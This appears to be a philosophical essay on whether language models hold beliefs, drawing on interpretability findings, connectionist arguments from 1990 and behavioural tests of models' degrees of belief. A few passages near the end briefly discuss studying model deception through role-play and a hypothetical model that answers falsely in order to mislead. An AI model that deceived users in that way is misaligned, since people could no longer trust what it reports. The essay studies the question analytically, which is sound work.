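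Researchers have much better evidence for what this state represents than they have in the case of the official language of France. The state varies with the story, and changing it alters the answer in a surprising way that the proposed algorithm predicts. But having this state doesn't mean the model believes that there is coffee in the container. The model tracks Carla's belief, and it could track a false belief equally well, just as a biographer can describe a mistaken belief without sharing it.

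So a circuit can represent a proposition and cause the matching answer without the model believing that proposition. Defenders of the fourth premise could say that the circuit really represents a longer proposition, that Carla believes there is coffee in the container, and that the model believes this. That may be right, but then producing the word "coffee" doesn't show which of the two propositions the circuit represents. The defenders would need to find what distinguishes representing a belief as Carla's from holding it.

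### Competition, silence and acceptance

A prompt can also contradict a stored fact. Suppose it contains the sentence "In this country's new constitution, the official language of France is German", followed by a question about the official language of France. One mechanism may copy "German" from the prompt while another uses the fact stored in the weights to raise the score of "French". Both mechanisms are active whichever word the model outputs, so the fourth premise could seem to give the model two contradictory beliefs.

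The distinction between standing beliefs and judgments removes some of the difficulty. The prompt hasn't changed the weights, so any standing belief that French is the official language is still there. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation, though a standard model doesn't carry those updates into the next one. But knowing which mechanism determined the answer doesn't show what kind of update occurred. The model could answer "German" because it takes the prompt as a correction or because it is continuing a piece of fiction. A better test is to ask the model later in the same conversation, outside any fiction, which language a visitor to a French government office should use.

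Mechanisms also compete when a model judges arguments. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible can outweigh a circuit that processes logical form. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. Researchers who found only the logical circuit would misunderstand how the model usually judges arguments.

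A model can also contain information that it doesn't express, as GPT-2 did with "Ringgit". A model can fail in this way once and still have a standing belief, provided that it uses the word elsewhere, for example when answering a question about exchange rates. If no ordinary prompt led the model to use the information and only a specially trained probe could find it, the information would be more like the age recorded in a tree's rings than a belief. A complex probe might also compute part of the answer itself.

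Acceptance is harder to tell apart from belief, because it can guide reasoning in nearly the same way. For the purpose of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. She draws conclusions from it, looks for evidence that fits it and defends it under questioning. But her acceptance is confined to the trial, and she can give it up when the trial ends. If she believed the client was innocent, that would also affect her other decisions, such as whether to lend the client money.

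Slocum and colleagues' prompted models behaved somewhat like the barrister, since they used the false claims widely but abandoned them under pressure. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires a role "appropriate for belief", but they don't explain how that role differs from the role of acceptance. The natural test is to change the task and see whether the state keeps its influence. For a chat model, the test may never be entirely conclusive, because nearly everything the model writes responds to some instruction, including the standing one to be a helpful assistant.

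### The most favourable reading

Beckmann and Queloz make the best case that such mechanisms do more than produce words. They write about understanding rather than belief. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it.

Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It is most active only when the bridge is present, though it responds weakly to similar landmarks. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore arguably meets both the information and use conditions, but as a concept rather than a proposition.

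The second tier is state-of-the-world understanding, which comes from factual links between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Beckmann and Queloz's most convincing example, however, involves no stored facts. It is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly, using linear probes that classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". When they changed the representation of a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

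The Othello network meets the conditions on representation much better than the France circuit does. The board changes with every move, so the network's state can correlate with the board. That state can also be wrong, as it was after the researchers changed it, and it affects many possible moves. In the last moves of a game, though, the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

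Principled understanding, the highest tier, replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. A small transformer was trained on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. With further training it learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle, and could then do sums it had never seen. No such rule connects France with French, so a fact like this can't rise above the second tier however well the model has learned it.

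This makes a reasonable case that some networks have and use states with content. But Beckmann and Queloz also describe a language model as a motley mix of mechanisms, with good circuits running alongside crude shortcuts, more like a committee than a single mind. They cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed the model's ability to recite memorised text and to answer factual questions without a source, but largely spared its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

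Recalling facts therefore seems to depend on much the same kind of weights as reciting text, so a model's ability to reason is weak evidence about how it recalls which language is spoken in France. This overlap doesn't prove that recall is only recitation, because a particular fact is relevant to few inputs even if the model understands it well.

### A shared workspace

Beckmann and Queloz think that these mechanisms mostly lack central control, but research that Anthropic published in July 2026 may qualify this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) is inspired by global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe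 the finding as a set of representations in a band of middle layers that the model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the subject by contrasting thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning with the automatic processing that controls their posture.

If a model has a workspace like this, it bears directly on the use condition, because a belief should be available for many purposes. Budding doubted that tacit knowledge is. A representation of France's language that the model could both report and reason with would be more like a belief than a pathway that only raises the score of "French". The representation would still be an activation, though, so a standing belief would have to be whatever in the weights brings it into the workspace when it is relevant.

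The connection with uniformity is weaker. Uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, concerns how a model represents truth. *J-Space*, a blog post about the research, says the main tool is the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false" in a model's activations. If one tool could read representations on any subject, researchers would have a uniform way to find contents, but that would not mean the model represents truth uniformly. "French" could be in the workspace because the model takes it to be France's language, because it is imagining a country where people speak it, or because a character in a story believes something about it.

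Researchers could test this by having a model state that French is the official language of an invented country, then suppose it, then report it as someone else's mistake. If the lens gave the same reading each time, it would be detecting content that all three attitudes share. If the readings differed in the same way for many other statements, that difference would be a good candidate for marking what the model believes rather than only represents.

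## Whether beliefs must be separate parts of a system

The fourth premise treats a belief as a part of a network that researchers could find and, in principle, remove. Philosophers debated this assumption long before anyone looked for circuits in a language model. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that common sense makes the same assumption about people, and that a certain kind of neural network has no such parts. They concluded that if human memory worked like such a network, beliefs would not exist.

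### Car keys and Inspector Clouseau

Ramsey and colleagues start their argument from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They regard this practice as a theory which holds, among other things, that beliefs are semantically interpretable and functionally discrete, and that they help cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

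Beliefs are semantically interpretable because they have contents that explain their effects. For example, someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

Beliefs are functionally discrete because a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that Henry needs other beliefs, about cars and refrigerators for example, before he can have the belief about the keys. Once he has those, he can gain or lose the belief about the keys without the others changing.

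Ramsey, Stich and Garon use Inspector Clouseau as their example of a causal role. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, Clouseau may have used only the belief about the train, even if he has known about the hotel for weeks, and there is normally a fact about which belief he used.

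Older psychological models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a particular search activated it. The circuit argument works only if a language model has a similar part for the fact about French, one that researchers can remove separately and that is active when the model uses the fact.

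### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network that seems to have no such parts. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. A dash in the table marks a combination they left out of training.

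| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The network did more than memorise the table. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it had not seen either.

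A network of this size has 73 weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input), and it uses them for every proposition. Each weight helps encode many propositions, and the information about each proposition is spread across many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that although one can ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel, it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a role in a particular judgement.

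They trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature that would explain why. People ordinarily treat those who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group they can generalise about, but the networks that store this information don't form a natural group when described by their weights and units.

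The comparison between Networks A and B shows less than it seems to, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different even when they learn the same propositions. Many of the differences between A and B may therefore have nothing to do with the extra proposition, that fish have eggs. It would have been fairer to teach Network A that proposition and see what changed.

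The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory works like Network A. It also covers only networks that meet three restrictions:

1. The network spreads its information widely over its weights and biases, so that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition.
2. Its individual hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols.
3. Its designers offer it as a theory of cognition, and not merely as an account of the machinery that carries cognition out.

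Even then, folk psychology could be wrong about beliefs and beliefs could still exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets don't exist. By contrast, scientists concluded that caloric, the fluid they once thought heat consisted of, doesn't exist, because the theory that replaced it had nothing resembling such a fluid. Ramsey and colleagues think that in networks like theirs, beliefs would turn out to be like caloric. They admit that no general rule distinguishes the two kinds of case, and that the decision is a judgement call.

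### Places where a belief might be hidden

Perhaps the network stores each proposition separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone looking at those addresses might have no idea where the sentence is, but a programmer who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such a hidden code in their networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that critics need to show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

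A more specific suggestion, that a belief is a pattern of activation, can't account for standing beliefs, which last while nobody is thinking of them. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, so it can't hold thousands of lasting beliefs in that form. A pattern can still be specific to one proposition. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition produces exactly this pattern.

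The obvious repair is to identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A has this disposition even when it is processing something else, just as a sugar cube is soluble while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last long enough, but they deny that dispositions are discrete causes. Network A is disposed to respond differently to "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fins", but the same weights produce both responses. When it responds to the first, there would be no fact about whether its disposition towards the second played a part. People ordinarily assume that there is such a fact about Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

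### Causes that are not separate parts

Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark for identifying which belief was active without finding a separate part for it. Clark asks what would have happened if the person had lacked the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause of the call and the belief about cats was not, however much the storage of the two overlaps.

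Stich replies with the example of Inspector Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau actually used his belief about the train. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning. Stich adds that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that could lead to the same conclusion.

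Ablating part of a network is much the same test, and it fails in the same way when a backup route takes over. Researchers can instead measure what each route contributes while both are intact, but this only helps if they already know which routes exist, and Clark wanted a test that didn't require knowing that.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, denies that a discrete belief needs a discrete part to realise it. She grants that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, but adds that beliefs rarely come and go one at a time. For example, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

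Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The gene is a distinct item with a distinct effect in molecular genetics, but the complicated structure that realises it may not be an important unit in biochemistry, and biochemical laws may not mention it. Nobody concludes from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. Likewise, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if the weights that realise it form no natural unit in a theory of networks. Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that information spread over a network can't cause anything, and Egan points out that they don't try to.

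Egan also cites a demonstration by Forster and Saidel of a very simple network that stores its representations in a distributed way but still allows a single one to be added or deleted. If this is right, Henry's kind of forgetting is possible in a system with no separate part for the thing forgotten. The demonstration does not show whether large networks work this way.

She also sees no reason why one kind of state must account for both stored beliefs and beliefs in use. Connection weights and the history of learning could explain stored beliefs, while current activations could explain beliefs in use. Chalmers makes a similar division for language models, and it weakens the objection that activation patterns don't last.

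Egan attributes a related argument about concepts to Martin Davies, whose account of tacit knowledge Budding uses. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies holds that, for a real thinker, both inferences must come from one internal state, the person's mastery of the concept of a bachelor. Distributed networks often lack such a state. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky acknowledged that in such a network the pattern for coffee in a cup resembles the pattern for coffee in a jar but is not identical to it. Davies concluded that if people's minds are networks of this kind, people are not thinkers. Egan replies that the common-sense view requires a shared ability but no particular mechanism behind it. On her view, the finding by Chen and colleagues that different wordings of a question depend on different neurons would not by itself rule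 out a single belief.

What common sense assumes about the machinery behind beliefs is partly an empirical question. Egan notes that children understand beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how minds store them. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents defenders of the assumption with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that some machinery implements our beliefs, as pieces of paper implement transactions in money, almost any network could meet the requirement. If it requires the machinery itself to divide into beliefs, scientific findings could conflict with it, but there is no good evidence that ordinary people require this.

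Bogdan and Egan make a good case that a network doesn't need separable parts to have beliefs. Their case doesn't show that a network without such parts has beliefs, and it doesn't help researchers read a belief from a circuit. If the weights that realise a belief may not form a recognisable unit, a researcher could examine every circuit in a model and still be unable to identify the belief.

Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument, which infers that there are no beliefs from the falsity of claims about them. Whether this follows depends on how the word "belief" refers. On one theory, it refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs. On another, it refers to whatever has caused people to use the word, even if they are wrong about much of its nature. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is the correct one in cases like this, so the claim that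 beliefs don't exist may be neither true nor false.

### Language models and the three restrictions

Language models only partly meet the first restriction. Yona and colleagues' entity neurons show that some information about one person is separable from information about another. Single facts look much less separable, because each circuit is used for a whole relation, and Chen and colleagues seriously damaged the model when they erased the neurons for every wording of a fact.

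The question is difficult partly because "distributed" can mean either that a network spreads a piece of information over many units or that it stores the information in a way that makes it inseparable from other information. Superposition is distributed in the first sense. A feature may involve thousands of neurons and still have its own direction, which researchers can change while leaving most other features nearly unchanged. The argument made by Ramsey and colleagues depends on the second sense. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are, in effect, ways to search for the hidden code that they admitted would undermine it. Researchers have used these methods to find components for concepts such as Texas and for simple operations such as closing brackets, but have not yet found a separate component for one stored proposition.

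The result for the second restriction is also mixed. Many individual neurons respond to unrelated things, so they make poor symbols, as the restriction requires. But if a direction in activation space can also count as a symbol, models have symbols for many people and places. Network A had no comparable symbols, or at least nobody had looked for them with these methods. Even so, a symbol for France does not represent the proposition that France's official language is French.

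The third restriction, which concerns what a network is for, doesn't transfer neatly to GPT-2. Ramsey and colleagues had in mind a network proposed as a theory of human memory. GPT-2 is itself the system whose beliefs are in question, so nobody needs to propose it as a theory of anything. The corresponding question is whether describing its weights and activations already describes its psychology, or only the machinery that realises one. If it describes only the machinery, a description in terms of beliefs could be true at a higher level, like the description of the sickle cell gene.

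The 1990 argument therefore doesn't show that language models lack beliefs, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts the circuit argument's requirement that a belief be a separable part with its own content. If they find only parts that handle a relation or a person, they should conclude that the model has few or no beliefs about single facts. Someone with a less strict view of what realises a belief can avoid this conclusion, but needs other evidence that the belief is there.

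### Belief without a circuit

Interpretationists look for evidence of beliefs in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder take their statement of the view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a circuit might explain how the system produces that behaviour, but the circuit is not part of what it is to have the belief.

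In Donald Davidson's version of the view, a person's attitudes are fixed by the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of them. Herrmann and Levinstein borrow his principle of charity. In another version, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, beliefs are more like patterns in behaviour than objects in the head. Stich observes that if Dennett is right, no discovery about internal mechanisms could show that an organism lacks beliefs, so long as it behaves appropriately, and the 1990 argument would then fail from the outset.

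According to interpretationism, giving right answers isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. Network A only outputs one number for each pair of animal and property, so saying that it believes dogs have fur predicts nothing that a list of its outputs wouldn't. Attributing a belief is useful only when it predicts many different kinds of behaviour, including some that nobody has yet observed.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen responses

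Smolin and Wilder tested whether this holds for nine language models. They used three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They gave every model 500 cases in each domain and asked for 16 responses to each. Three responses were probability judgements, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill.

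Their statistical model allows each case only one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* alone:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). α and β are the same for all cases, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together they determine the degree of belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the language model switches between them. Suppose the two answers are equally likely at a degree of belief of 0.1, and *z* is 0.3. The chance of a "yes" is then about 79 per cent if β is 1 and over 99 per cent if β is 4.

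To test the statistical model, they inferred *z* for new cases from the probability judgements alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate for a domain, or a way of framing the decision, that they had not used to fit the statistical model. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

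This is the kind of evidence interpretationists ask for, because one attribution predicts many responses. Even on their terms, though, it is limited to judgements the model makes on the spot, since the cases concern uncertain matters described in the prompt. The results don't show whether the model has a standing belief about the language of France. To test for one, the method would need a range of cases on which the model's confidence varied.

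The answers might also agree because the model links a patient's age to each of the 16 responses separately. The responses would then rise and fall together without any one state behind them. An interpretationist might not object, since the behaviour would be the same, but a representationalist would, because none of the model's internal states would play the role of a belief about the patient. Smolin and Wilder allow for this disagreement when they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

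### Beliefs that change with the context

If a model has beliefs, they might belong to the model together with its current text rather than to the model alone. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same weights thus led to different degrees of belief, depending on what the model had just written.

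People also change their minds while thinking, so this alone is no objection to belief. More worrying results come from text that shouldn't count as evidence or wasn't meant to persuade. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about moral and political questions and gave them related choices to make. A model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then took part in debates, faced attempts at persuasion, or simply did research and read documents on the subject. Afterwards, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted significantly.

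Friedman and Duede use such cases to argue that researchers can't identify beliefs by examining internal states alone. They describe the usual method as finding an internal representation and checking it against a list of what beliefs do, such as the conditions of Herrmann and Levinstein. They object that mere acceptance, like the barrister's acceptance that her client is innocent, could pass the same checks. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance can change with the stakes. A probe that classifies statements as true or false in one setting can't reveal this difference.

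Some philosophers think that people's minds are fragmented, with different beliefs available in different situations. To find out whether a model's beliefs are fragmented in this way, researchers would have to question it in many situations.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience, in which nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had to see birds flying before they could ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the instructions, the wording of prompts, the available tools and the length and content of the preceding conversation. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the state in question. Even a severe test supports a conclusion only about the kind of context in which researchers ran it.

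Their criticism applies better to probes than to interventions. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, they judged the result by what the model wrote, so the experiment was already partly behavioural. But they tested the swap on a narrow type of question, as most circuit studies do. Finding out whether the same features guide a model when it plans a journey or plays a character would require the variety that Friedman and Duede call for.

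Role-play makes the problem harder. Smith and colleagues point out that models' default persona has rarely been willing to deceive, so researchers often study deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario. It is then unclear whether the model is really trying to create a false belief or following an instruction to play someone who is, since its answers could be the same in either case.

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Varying the scenario can help distinguish these explanations. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, the second looks better. Researchers can similarly tell a model that the user already knows the truth, or that the story has ended, and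 see which of its answers change.

### Rival interpretations of the same behaviour

Behaviour can be consistent across many contexts and still fit more than one set of beliefs. A model that calls German the official language of France may believe this and want to be helpful, or it may believe that the language is French and want to mislead. The belief that best explains the answer depends on which desire we assume. More evidence will rule out some combinations of belief and desire, but the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and Davidson after him, argued that even all the possible evidence might leave several that fit.

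*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this argument to Chalmers's hope of "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit the system equally well, there may be no unique record to recover. The log's contents will depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that one must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

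In Smolin and Wilder's study, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in other terms. The models may be inconsistent, or, as the researchers mention, they may be averse to risk, in which case the behaviour could be rational. The researchers also had to choose a scale for belief. They tied *z* to the probabilities that the models state, so that a typical stated probability of 0.3 corresponds to a degree of belief of 0.3. If a model systematically understated its confidence, a different scale would give it a different score but predict its decisions equally well.

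Some of this freedom is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If two scales rank a model's beliefs in the same order, both will show that it thinks one patient is more likely to be ill than another. But the choice between calling a false statement an honest mistake and calling it a lie matters. Looking inside the network provides more evidence but doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for a single tiny network.

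### Belief and pretence

Representationalists have a reply to interpretationism that is especially strong for language models. Suppose researchers told a model to play a doctor who sees kidney disease everywhere, and it played the part perfectly. Its stated probabilities, screening decisions and bets might all fit a single degree of belief, but that number would describe the doctor rather than the model. Coherent responses therefore don't establish that the model itself holds the belief, because a good performance would produce them too.

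Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech remotely. Folk psychology would predict its behaviour very well, yet the robot may have no beliefs, and any it does have don't cause what it does. So behaving like a believer is good evidence of belief, but it is not the same as having beliefs.

An interpretationist can answer that pretence usually shows over time. Actors stop acting when they go home, and a model that is only playing a doctor should give different answers once the role-play ends. If it gave the doctor's answers in every context, even when it had every reason to stop, it would be hard to say why this was pretence. This answer is persuasive for people, who have lives outside their roles. It is weaker for a language model because training also shaped the helpful assistant that remains after the role-play, and some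 researchers regard that assistant as another character.

The robot is also an imperfect comparison. Nobody outside a language model chooses its words as it produces them, so it passes the only test Egan draws from the example, that no external agent is operating the system. Beyond that, she requires only that the system's behaviour come from internal states with the causes and effects that common sense associates with beliefs. Those states could be spread across the whole network. The possibility of pretence is therefore a reason to look inside a model, but not a reason to expect that any beliefs it has will be parts that can be removed.
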